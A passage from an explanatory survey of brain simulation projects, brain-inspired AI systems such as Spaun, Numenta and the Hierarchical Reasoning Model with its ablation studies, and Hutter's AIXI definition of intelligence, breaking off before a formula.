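His team recorded the electrical behaviour of neurons in slices of rat brain and traced their shapes. A program then filled a virtual block of cortex with copies of these neurons. It marked a possible synapse wherever an axon passed close enough to another neuron's branches, then deleted some until the totals matched measurements from real tissue. This method produces plausible wiring for a typical rat rather than a copy of a particular rat's wiring.

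The main result, published in 2015, was a model of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses, representing roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of tissue. It reproduced several experimental findings that the team had not used to tune it, such as how waves of activity spread through the tissue. Critics replied that it did nothing recognisable as seeing, feeling or learning, and that nobody could say which of its many details mattered. A later model covered 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex. EPFL closed the project at the end of 2024, and Markram's new Open Brain Institute took over its models and software. By then the ten years had passed without a simulation of a whole rodent brain at this level of detail, let alone a human one.

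The Human Brain Project was much larger. In January 2013 the European Commission chose it as one of two flagship research programmes, each with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Markram, who led the proposal, promoted it as a way to simulate the human brain within the decade, but the proposal also included databases, medical research, robotics and new computers.

Many neuroscientists thought the promise was premature, because nobody knew enough about the brain's components to build a meaningful model of the whole. Their discontent became a public protest in 2014, when the project's leaders removed research on cognition from its core. In July, more than 150 scientists sent the Commission an open letter threatening to boycott the project, and hundreds more signed later. They objected to the project's narrow aims and to its management, in which the same few people set the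 direction and had a strong say over the money.

A mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism in March 2015. The project replaced its three-man executive committee, which included Markram. It also brought back research on cognition and concentrated on building shared tools. The project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain and EBRAINS, an online platform for data and software, but did not simulate a human brain.

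Tangermann writes in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the project largely fell flat. This is a fair judgment of the project's headline promise, but not of its software. In EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite*, Markus Diesmann, who works on brain simulation at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, credits the project with long-standing support for NEST, a widely used program for simulating networks of spiking neurons.

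The two projects are weak evidence against whole brain emulation as the 2008 roadmap describes it, because neither tried to scan and copy a single brain. They are stronger evidence against the idea that engineers can make up for missing brain maps with statistics and computing power. They also show that schedules are unreliable until researchers have established what a model must contain.

### Networks the size of a brain

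Brain simulations became large long before they became accurate. By 2011, IBM had run a network of about a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses. That is just over 1 percent of the human brain's 86 billion neurons, though the title of Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) gives a higher figure. More recent simulations are far larger or far more detailed.

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation has more than 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 brain regions, and each neuron is divided into hundreds of compartments. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire (2025) that one second of activity took at most 32 seconds to simulate, while simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

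The model's wiring is much less detailed than its neurons. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) lists the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connectivity as the model's main sources. Researchers made the connectivity atlas by injecting tracers into successive brain regions and seeing where the fibres led. It shows how strongly regions connect, but not which neurons connect to each other. The model has about 2,900 synapses per neuron, while software counted about 4,400 per neuron in the MICrONS block.

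The Fugaku model also lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. The university's release does not mention any comparison of the model's activity with recordings from living mice. Arkhipov called the run a demonstration of technical feasibility and warned that a brain model on a supercomputer is not necessarily "complete or accurate".

The Jülich network, by contrast, is enormous but uses simple neurons. News reports in late 2025 described a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cortex, on the German supercomputer JUPITER. Tangermann writes that the team had demonstrated such a network could run there, but *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) presents that size as a projection.

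The largest network they ran had 230 million point neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 graphics processors of the Italian machine Leonardo. To estimate what larger machines could hold, they had four processors each build their share of a much bigger network, without the rest of it, and measured the memory and time this took. This is good evidence that a network of that size would fit, but no signals passed through the partial networks, so the test gives no simulation speed for JUPITER and no activity to compare with a brain.

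Each neuron in the network receives 11,250 connections from neurons that the program picks at random, regardless of their position. Golosio and colleagues also ran a more realistic model of 32 visual areas in a macaque's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons, which ran about 15 times slower than real time. They compared its activity with the activity produced by an earlier version of their own software. This shows that the new program calculates the same model correctly, but not that the model behaves like a macaque.

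Two Chinese teams have run networks with 86 billion neurons. A group at Fudan University reported one in 2024, using its Digital Brain system, introduced in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022). The simulation ran 120 times slower than real time and covered about five minutes of simulated activity. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its own members and gave each neuron an average of about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the number in a human brain. They adjusted the model to fit the slow changes in blood oxygen that MRI detects, then compared it with brain activity using only signals of that kind.

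In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe the largest simulation so far, with 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. They divided the brain into 19,968 small blocks and used MRI to estimate how strongly each block connects to every other. That gives at most 400 million numbers, or one for every 250,000 synapses. Statistical rules and a random number generator supply the remaining detail.

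The program does not need to store these synapses, because it can regenerate a neuron's connections from the same random seed each time the neuron fires, then discard them after use. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22 percent of the original. Regeneration works only because the synapses never change and none has to match a particular synapse in a real brain, so it wouldn't work for a measured connectome. LineShine could probably store a measured connectome, since its total memory of about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ bytes is nearly five times what 170 trillion synapses would need at 16 bytes each. But moving that much data would slow the simulation.

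| Simulation | Neuron model | Source of the wiring | Speed | Check against recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, over 9 million neurons | Hundreds of compartments | Tracer maps of regions and data on cell types | Up to 32 times slower than real time | None described in the university's release |
| Jülich network for JUPITER, 20 billion neurons | Point neurons | Random | None, because the size is a projection | None |
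| Fudan's Digital Brain, 86 billion neurons | Point neurons | MRI of one person | 120 times slower than real time | Fitted to MRI signals |
| CerebroSim on LineShine, 86 billion neurons | Point neurons | MRI and statistical rules | Simulated time not given | Mismatch with MRI signals |

Feng and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch in the last row and hope that better models of blood flow will eliminate it. They left out plasticity because biologists do not know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain.

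### Whether size brings new behaviour

Diesmann defends very large simulations by arguing that "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones". Thomas Nowotny, a professor at the University of Sussex, replied that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain but "can't make simulations of the brain". Tangermann takes both quotations from a *New Scientist* article.

Diesmann's claim is sound for at least one kind of behaviour, synchronised firing. If each neuron receives 11,250 inputs at random, as in the Jülich network, any two neurons in a network of 100,000 share about a tenth of their inputs, so they tend to fire together. In a network of 20 billion, they share fewer than one in a million. A small model therefore produces synchrony that a large one would not. Modellers can reduce the overlap by giving each neuron fewer inputs, but that changes the activity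 too. In a small model, they also have to replace signals from missing regions with artificial noise. A full-sized network removes these distortions, which makes it useful for studying brain rhythms or seizures.

A large enough network will not necessarily start to think or perceive. In the fly model, shuffling the connection strengths almost always abolished the response to sugar, although the network stayed the same size. If a reflex that crosses a few synapses depends on specific wiring, a human skill or memory very probably does too. For anyone who wants to copy a particular brain, Nowotny is right.

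The exact wiring may still matter less to someone who only wants a general intelligence. The human genome has about three billion letters, or some 750 million bytes, so it can't list 170 trillion synapses. A baby's brain must get most of its wiring from general rules of growth, from chance and from its own activity. If modellers knew those rules, they might grow a generic brain in software and educate it without scanning anyone. This is the strongest argument for building brains from statistics, but it depends on knowing the rules of development and learning. The Fugaku model and CerebroSim cannot test the idea, because their connections never change.

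### The mouse as the next target

Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, has chosen the mouse as its next target. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but computing power is not the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse model with fairly simple neurons would need one or two terabytes of memory and about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which a handful of the best graphics processors could provide.

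The data needed to emulate a mouse brain are much further away. Eon built its fly from a complete connectome, but well under 0.2 percent of the mouse connectome has been proofread. Researchers can record about a million of a mouse's neurons at once, between 1 and 2 percent of the total. If Eon began before the map was finished, it would have to generate the wiring statistically, as Blue Brain did. The result could be a useful model of mice in general, but it would not be an upload of any particular mouse.

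According to an assessment the Allen Institute published in May 2026, scientists expect full emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish larva in three to eight years, and a human emulation is probably a few decades off. The assessment gives no date for a mouse. A human emulation would need something like an entire data centre and an unprecedented amount of money.

The assessment summarises the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, so it is not an independent opinion. Arkhipov and Eon's Philip Shiu co-wrote that report, and both have reason to be hopeful about work they do themselves. The forecast for the fly is easier to test than the one for humans. If nobody has a fly emulation that learns and passes tests on individual neurons by 2034, the estimate of a few decades for humans will look too optimistic as well.

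## AI projects inspired by the brain

Critics of Blue Brain complained that nobody could say which of the simulation's many details mattered. Designers of brain-inspired AI have to decide which details of the brain matter before they start, because they are betting that a few principles of its design account for most of its intelligence.

Borrowing from the brain has worked at least once, in machine vision. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in one small part of the view, and other cells that seem to combine their signals. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with a similar arrangement. He borrowed this one idea about wiring and left out spikes, neuromodulators and almost everything else about the brain. Later networks based on his design, trained with a method that draws little on biology, dominated image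 recognition for years.

### Why building might be easier than understanding

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on the safety of brain-like AI, makes the general case for brain-inspired AI in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. He distinguishes what a circuit does from how it does it. The mechanism may be hopelessly complicated, because evolution can exploit any physical side effect that happens to help. In 1996, for example, Adrian Thompson used a computer version of natural selection to design a circuit of 37 logic gates. The circuit seemed to depend on stray electromagnetic effects, and it ran differently on supposedly identical chips. A neuron has many more side effects for evolution to exploit.

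What a circuit does for the animal should be much simpler than how the circuit works. Byrnes's main example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that moves a lobster's stomach. Biologists have had its wiring diagram for decades and still cannot fully explain how it works. But it produces a rhythm, which a programmer can do with a single line of code.

Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex. On this view, it builds a predictive model from patterns in its inputs, outputs and rewards, and uses the model to choose rewarding actions. Any useful feature of the neocortex must therefore improve the predictions or speed up the search for a good action, and a programmer could find another way to do the same. Byrnes is less sure about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which control instincts. An instinct might help in 500 situations and harm in 499 others, with no simple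 reason for its exact form.

This implies, oddly, that human intelligence should be easier to understand than a 100-neuron worm's nervous system. Any detail of the worm's neurons might be an accident, or an adaptation to something that happens once in five generations. Human intelligence is a known set of abilities, such as holding conversations and inventing technology, so researchers know what they are trying to explain.

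Byrnes admits that this confidence is partly a gut feeling and that many neuroscientists disagree. The argument is convincing for the lobster because everybody already knows which output matters. But "predict and choose" describes the neocortex only very loosely, and Byrnes accepts that the brain does it partly with techniques that nobody understands yet and that an AGI could need.

### One circuit, repeated across the cortex

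Brain-inspired AI looks much more promising if the cortex repeats a single design. In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle found that neurons in a narrow vertical column of cortex respond to similar stimuli. In 1978 he proposed that all parts of the neocortex perform the same basic operation, and that some areas handle vision and others hearing because they receive different inputs. If he was right, engineers need to discover only one circuit and one learning method, which they can then repeat.

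The essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* collects evidence for this idea. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That region developed edge-detecting cells like those of the visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see. Some blind people navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which brain scans show they process largely in what would normally be visual cortex. The genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, and the essay argues that growth instead repeats simple patterns, so a large area may need no more genetic instructions than a small one.

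The rival view, which the essay calls evolved modularity, is that the mind has many specialised programs that evolved for tasks such as recognising faces or choosing mates. One piece of evidence is that the same functional areas appear in nearly the same places in every person. The ferrets' rerouted cortex also worked less well than normal visual cortex, though the surgery may have caused this. These experiments also only replace one sense with another, so they don't show that visual cortex could learn a non-sensory task such as planning.

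The anatomy of the cortex also varies between areas. The primary visual cortex has more densely packed neurons than other areas, the motor cortex has hardly any of the layer that receives most sensory input elsewhere, and neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex have many times more synapses than those in its visual cortex. In *The cortical column* (2005), Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams argued that columns may have no function. Some squirrel monkeys have columns that separate signals from the two eyes and others do not, with no obvious difference in how well they see.

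A weaker version of Mountcastle's idea, with one family of circuits and local variations, fits most of this evidence. It would still leave engineers with far less to discover than if every ability needed its own program. But the essay also cites the success of deep learning as evidence, because that success comes from simple, general learning methods and fast hardware. This is at least as good an argument for ignoring the brain, since if many general learning methods work, nobody needs to find the one the brain uses. The essay adds that many different learning algorithms develop features like those of the cortex when trained on suitable sensory data, so finding such features in a program is weak evidence that it learns as a brain does.

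### Spaun and Numenta

Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo published in 2012, was the most ambitious attempt of its time to get varied behaviour from simulated neurons. It had 2.5 million point neurons, arranged in groups representing particular brain areas. It received images of digits and symbols and wrote its answers with a simulated arm.

Eliasmith's team borrowed two main principles from the brain. The first was compression. Each stage of Spaun's visual system reduced an image to a shorter list of numbers, and the final list could represent the image in memory or in a calculation. The second was a central switch modelled on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. The switch controlled where each group of neurons could send information, so the same network could change tasks without anyone altering it.

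Spaun could do eight tasks. It recognised handwritten digits with about 94 percent accuracy, copied them in their original style, counted, recalled lists and completed patterns like those in intelligence tests. When it recalled a list, it made more mistakes in the middle than at the ends, as people do. But it could not learn new tasks. Its range of behaviour came mostly from its designers, who had calculated most of the connection strengths in advance so that each group of neurons would perform a chosen mathematical operation. Spaun learned from experience in only one task, a simple gambling game.

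Numenta, a Californian company that Jeff Hawkins, Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George founded in 2005, started from Mountcastle's hypothesis instead. Its researchers read the neuroscience literature, looked for a theory of what a piece of cortex computes, and wrote programs to test it. Their first theory, hierarchical temporal memory, treats the cortex as a device for learning sequences. Each model cell learns to recognise the patterns that usually come just before it fires, so the network continually predicts its next input and detects when a prediction fails.

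Numenta's program was useful for spotting unusual behaviour in streams of data, such as readings from a server. In 2015 it did better than several rivals on a benchmark that Numenta had designed. It did not lead to anything close to general intelligence, and by 2023 the company was selling software that ran ordinary language models more cheaply. A separate organisation, the Thousand Brains Project, continues to develop Hawkins's later theory that each cortical column learns complete models of objects by tracking where a sensor is as it moves over them. The project's open-source program can recognise dozens of household objects in a simulated world by moving a sensor across them.

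George left Numenta and co-founded Vicarious in 2010. The company's vision system, published in 2017, represented the outlines and surfaces of objects separately and used feedback from higher levels to settle ambiguities, both ideas taken from studies of the visual cortex. It could solve about two thirds of a common type of CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites used to keep out bots, after training on far fewer examples than competing systems needed. This is better evidence for the bet than Spaun, because the borrowed principles came with a measurable advantage, though only on a narrow task.

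### Testing the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

None of these systems shows how much its brain-inspired parts contributed, because that requires removing or replacing them and measuring the difference. Several groups have now done this with one system, which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence introduced in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a fast module and a slow module. Each is a small transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models. The fast module updates its state at every step, using the puzzle, its own previous state and the state of the slow module. The slow module updates only after the fast one has taken several steps, and the answer comes from its final state. The system then repeats this procedure up to 16 times, each time starting from where it left off. During training, it receives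 a correction after each pass.

Wang and colleagues based HRM's design on three features of the brain: higher areas of the cortex integrate information over longer periods than lower ones, different levels have different rhythms, and feedback connections let the brain refine its first impressions. They also avoided the usual method of training such networks, which traces each error back through every earlier step, because a brain is unlikely to store a record of all those steps. HRM instead traces errors only through the last update of each module.

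HRM's results attracted a lot of attention. The model has 27 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, far fewer than a language model has. It scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from two or three examples how one coloured grid turns into another. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger system of the time, scored 34.5 percent. HRM also solved 55 percent of a set of very hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 of them, while the language models solved none.

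ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, first checked the score on 100 puzzles that are not public. HRM scored 32 percent, which ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* calls impressive for such a small model. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2 percent.

Konstantin Schürholt, who led the analysis, then replaced the two modules with a single ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters and changed nothing else. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also does more computation, so the remaining gap may not be due to its hierarchy. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of the comparison in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*.

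The repeated passes mattered much more. Allowing one extra pass raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using repeated passes during training. A model trained with many passes but tested with only one still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one pass.

ARC Prize also found that HRM was learning individual puzzles more than a general way of solving them. When it was trained on only the 400 puzzles it would be tested on, instead of all 960, its score fell only from 41 to 31 percent. The training data included the worked examples for those 400 puzzles, but not the answers HRM had to give. During the test, HRM receives only a new grid and a label for the puzzle, and it must already have learned what the label means. It therefore can't attempt a puzzle that was not part of its training, which is a severe limitation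 for a system presented as a step towards general reasoning.

Two more studies appeared in October 2025. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module and doubled the size of the fast one. On Sudoku, this simpler version did as well as HRM or slightly better, and trained in less than half the time. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the design further with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses one small network to update both a draft answer and a set of working notes. Its design does not rely on arguments from biology. With at most 7 million parameters, TRM solved 87 percent of the hard Sudokus and scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1. The paper won first prize in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

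The table shows what happened to each system's score when researchers changed one part.

| System and test | Change | Original score (%) | Changed score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, ARC-AGI-1 | Ordinary transformer instead of two modules | 39.0 | 35.7 |
| HRM, ARC-AGI-1 | One pass instead of repeated passes with corrections | 39 | 19 |
| TRM, hard Sudokus | Separate networks for notes and answer | 87.4 | 82.4 |
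| TRM, hard Sudokus | Notes and answer merged into one state | 87.4 | 71.9 |
| TRM, hard Sudokus | Errors traced only through the last updates, as in HRM | 87.4 | 56.5 |

The last row counts against the biological argument. The training shortcut that Wang and colleagues defended as more brain-like lowered TRM's score by 31 points, to almost the same level as HRM's 55 percent. Ge and colleagues add that the shortcut is not especially brain-like, since errors still have to travel backwards through the layers of each module, and many image generators train in a similar way.

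The fourth row is more encouraging, because keeping two states helps TRM even though one network can update both. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) found a possible reason. They merged the two states into one, but made some parts of it change quickly and others slowly, and read the answer only from the slow parts. This beat TRM by 3.8 points on the hard Sudokus. They think the slow parts help by stopping the network from memorising its training puzzles. The principle of different speeds that Wang and colleagues borrowed from the brain may therefore be worth keeping, even if the hierarchy of modules is not.

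Other studies from 2026 mostly reach similar conclusions. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) tests the addition of a second, slower state while holding computation and the number of parameters constant. The change improved three benchmarks by more than a point, worsened three others by more than a point, and substantially reduced performance on a set of mathematics problems. Both states shared one module, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from separate modules. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compares shared and separate modules and finds neither consistently better. By contrast, *HRM-Text* (2026) applies the design to language and reports better results than other networks with repeated steps, but its comparisons change several things at once.

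Wang and colleagues made another argument from biology, based on the dimensionality of each module's activity, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which it varies. The dimensionality was 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one, a ratio of about 3, compared with about 2.25 between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. The difference between the modules was absent before training, so HRM had learned it. Wang and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and there is a simpler explanation. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that, on Sudoku, the slow module's state is a gradually improving draft of the solution. Since every puzzle has a different solution, that state probably has to vary in many directions, whether or not HRM resembles the mouse cortex.

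These tests show that an idea from the brain can lead to a good program without explaining why the program is good. The most valuable part of HRM was repeated refinement, which resembles feedback in the brain, but computer scientists had already used it in 2018 in a network called the Universal Transformer. The tests provide less evidence about the brain's actual hierarchy, which HRM copies very loosely. Other brain-inspired researchers use the word "hierarchy" differently. In a forum discussion, *How Does the Hierarchical Reasoning Model Fit into the TBP*, the Thousand Brains Project replied that HRM is closer to the project's idea of hierarchy than an ordinary stack of layers is, but still fundamentally different.

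### Astera and Flourish

Wang and colleagues took their principles from existing neuroscience. Two much larger efforts plan to discover new ones in their own laboratories.

The Astera Institute, a nonprofit that Jed McCaleb co-founded, has paired a neuroscience programme with an AI programme. In December 2025, Astera (2025) announced that Doris Tsao would lead the neuroscience programme, which would receive more than $600 million over ten years. Two months later, McCaleb (2026) committed more than $1 billion over the coming decade to neuro-inspired AGI research led by Dileep George, who had most recently worked at Google DeepMind. The second sum may include the first, but it alone is more than the Human Brain Project spent.

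Tsao hypothesizes that the brain represents the world with a limited set of basic units and rules for combining them, much as people can form endlessly many sentences from words and grammar. Her team plans to record from large numbers of neurons while animals see and do many different things, and to work out the units and rules from the recordings. They will then stimulate neurons in a pattern that, according to the rules, should produce a particular perception. If they can reliably create or change what the animal perceives, they will have good evidence that they have understood the units and rules.

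A small-scale precedent dates from 2017, when Le Chang and Doris Tsao showed that cells in a monkey's face-recognition areas each respond to one combination of facial features. They reconstructed the faces a monkey was looking at from the activity of about 200 cells. Faces are an unusually convenient case because the brain has areas devoted to them and researchers can describe any face with about 50 numbers, which nobody can yet do for a plan or an argument.

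George's group will try to build systems with the abilities that Tsao's group studies. Astera's *Neuro-AI* lists the group's questions, including how an agent can keep learning as its surroundings change and how it can tell which of its actions earned a reward that came much later. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, who joined with George, will work on programs that model the world at several levels of abstraction so that they can plan far ahead. The group will measure its progress on tasks where people do much better than the best AI. As of early 2026, Astera had announced people, money and hypotheses for the joint programme, but no results.

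Flourish, an American company founded in 2025 by the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams, hopes to find the core algorithm of the cortex. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a plan to equip a laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns. The company wants to build AI that learns continuously and uses less than a tenth of the power of current hardware, and it reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Investors have valued it at $2.5 billion, but it has not yet shown an algorithm.

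Flourish is therefore relying on two uncertain assumptions, that columns are real functional units and that pictures of them can show how they compute. Horton and Adams doubt the first, and the worm's wiring diagram alone did not show how the worm's nervous system computes.

### Could neuroscience find the algorithm?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502. The Apple I used this chip, and early Atari game consoles used a slightly modified form of it. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its 3,510 transistors and all their connections, and built a working simulation. This gave Jonas and Kording a perfect connectome and a complete recording of every part, a combination neuroscientists do not have for any brain. They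 treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

They first disabled each transistor in turn, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each affected only one or two games. A careless researcher could wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*, but these parts perform simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that one game uses and another does not.

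Other standard methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors switched more often when the last point drawn on the screen had a certain brightness, much as neurons in the visual cortex respond most to certain stimuli, but those transistors had no direct role in controlling brightness. A statistical method for finding the main patterns in the activity picked out the chip's clock signal, but a researcher who did not know the chip had a clock might not have recognised it. None of the methods revealed that the chip fetches instructions from memory and carries them out one by one.

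Jonas and Kording accept that brains have far more parallel activity than microprocessors, that neurons have many more inputs than transistors, and that evolution does not work like a team of engineers. Brains also tolerate damage much better, so removing one part at a time might be more or less informative in a chip than in a brain. But these differences don't explain why the same methods should work better on the brain, which is the harder system. Jonas and Kording recommend trying new methods first on artificial systems, where researchers can check the answer.

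A better reply is that good experimenters would have fed the chip short inputs of their own choosing and watched how the output changed, instead of letting it run three complicated games. Researchers learned much more about the worm by stimulating chosen neurons than they would have from another wiring diagram. Tsao's plan to write patterns into the brain follows the same logic.

Neuroscientists also do better when they know what they are looking for. In the 1980s computer scientists developed temporal difference learning, in which a program learns from the gap between the reward it expected and the reward it got. In the 1990s Read Montague, Peter Dayan, Wolfram Schultz and others noticed that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys roughly matches this gap. The neurons fire more after an unexpected reward, stay at their usual rate after an expected one, and pause when an expected reward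 doesn't arrive. This is probably the clearest case of neuroscientists identifying an algorithm in the brain. It supports Byrnes's expectation that most progress will come from researchers who already know what useful algorithms might look like. It is less encouraging for Flourish and Astera, because the computer scientists had the algorithm first and didn't need the brain to find it.

The microprocessor study also supports emulation in a way that critics of emulation seldom mention. The simulated chip ran all three games correctly. Its builders had copied the parts and connections from photographs, and the copy did not depend on Jonas and Kording's analysis. As supporters of whole brain emulation would predict, the copy worked even though the analysis failed. But it worked because every transistor follows a simple, known rule, and neuroscientists do not yet have such a rule for neurons.

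### Shared tools and partial knowledge

Brain-inspired AI and emulation use many of the same instruments and share data. Flourish wants to study columns with the kind of microscopes used to make connectomes, and Tsao's recordings and stimulation would help emulation researchers work out how structure produces activity. In May 2026 the Allen Institute described how Denis Turcu and Stefan Mihalas were using the MICrONS map of mouse cortex to design a new learning method. Turcu and Mihalas suspect that the two types of excitatory synapse in the map learn differently. One type might adjust using only the activity of the two neurons it joins, and the other using information from the wider network. Their artificial network can switch between two corresponding methods during training. They had not yet released their results.

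A discovery about the brain can be enough for brain-inspired AI but only a start for emulation. AI designers could immediately try Turcu and Mihalas's idea about the two types of synapse in a network of any size, and keep it if it helped, even if the biological explanation later turned out to be wrong. If the idea is right, emulators would still have to find out exactly how each type behaves in every kind of neuron. Money spent on mapping brains may therefore produce brain-inspired AI before it produces an emulation, which some people consider a danger of funding emulation.

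In the comments on his essay, Byrnes expects human-level AGI to arrive before anyone can upload a mind. He doubts that even a scan of every neuron and synapse would preserve someone's personality, because odd circuits, especially in the brainstem, may depend on details the scan would miss. Designers of an AGI could leave those circuits out.

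## AIXI, a definition of general intelligence that ignores the brain

Designers of brain-inspired AI try to work out which features of the brain an AGI could do without. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, defines an ideal agent called AIXI without using any features of the brain. The definition is an equation rather than a program. It specifies what an agent with unlimited computing power should do in a world it initially knows nothing about.

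*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) lists behaviourism, the psychological study of behaviour without reference to inner mental life, among the fields the theory draws on. But nothing in the equation describes how people think or how neurons work.

### Actions, observations and rewards

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle, it takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its only goal is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime.

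*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a guessing game. In each round, somebody tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one. If they are biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

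Almost any task fits this scheme. In chess, the reward could be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. Legg and Hutter use rewards because some machines, like animals trained with treats, may not understand instructions.

### Weighing every explanation

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to guess the rules from what it has seen so far. Many rules will fit. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58. People choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

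In 1964 Ray Solomonoff expressed this preference mathematically. His method treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation and discards those whose output contradicts the observations. Each remaining program has a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where *L* is its length in bits. This is the probability of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves the weight. To predict the next symbol, the method adds up the weights of the programs that output each possible symbol.

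Solomonoff's method learns very fast, if one ignores the computation it requires. According to *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024), if the shortest program that generates a stream of data is *N* bits long, the method makes fewer than *N* mistakes and then predicts the rest perfectly. It needs no information about the source beyond the data itself.

### The formula and a small example

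Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictions with a rule for choosing actions. In cycle *k*, AIXI takes this action:

*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ, *r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ, *r*ₘ) { (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × Σ(*q*) 2⁻ᴸ }

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a*ₖ | The action in the current cycle |
| *o*ₖ, *r*ₖ | The observation and reward that follow it |
| *m* | The last cycle of the agent's life |
| *q* | A program that might be the environment |
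| *L* | The length of *q* in bits |
| Σ(*q*) | A sum over all programs that would turn the agent's actions into exactly this history of observations and rewards |
| Σ(*o*, *r*) | A sum over every observation and reward that could come next |
| max(*a*) | The value of the best available action |
| arg max(*a*) | The best action itself |

The programs run on a "reference machine", a universal computer that can run any program. The choice of machine, like the choice of a programming language, determines how long each program is.

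To see how the formula works, suppose the agent is using a device with two buttons. It has pressed the left button once and received 4 points, and only three programs could be running the device.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1/16 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 4 |

The first press rules out C. A has four times the weight of B, so the agent gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. If only one press remains, pressing left earns 4 points for certain and pressing right earns an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent presses left.

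With ten presses left, always pressing left would earn 40 points. If the agent tries the right button first, it will earn 100 points if B is true. If A is true, it will earn nothing on the first press and 36 points from pressing left the other nine times. The average is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 36 = 48.8, so it presses right. The agent explores without being programmed to be curious, because the information is worth more than the 4 points it risks.

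The agent's choice depends heavily on the lengths. If B took 12 bits instead of four, its probability would be 1 in 1,025, and the agent would try the right button only if it had at least 683 presses left.

### A measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to define intelligence itself. They collected definitions of human intelligence from psychologists and other experts, and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent *π* is:

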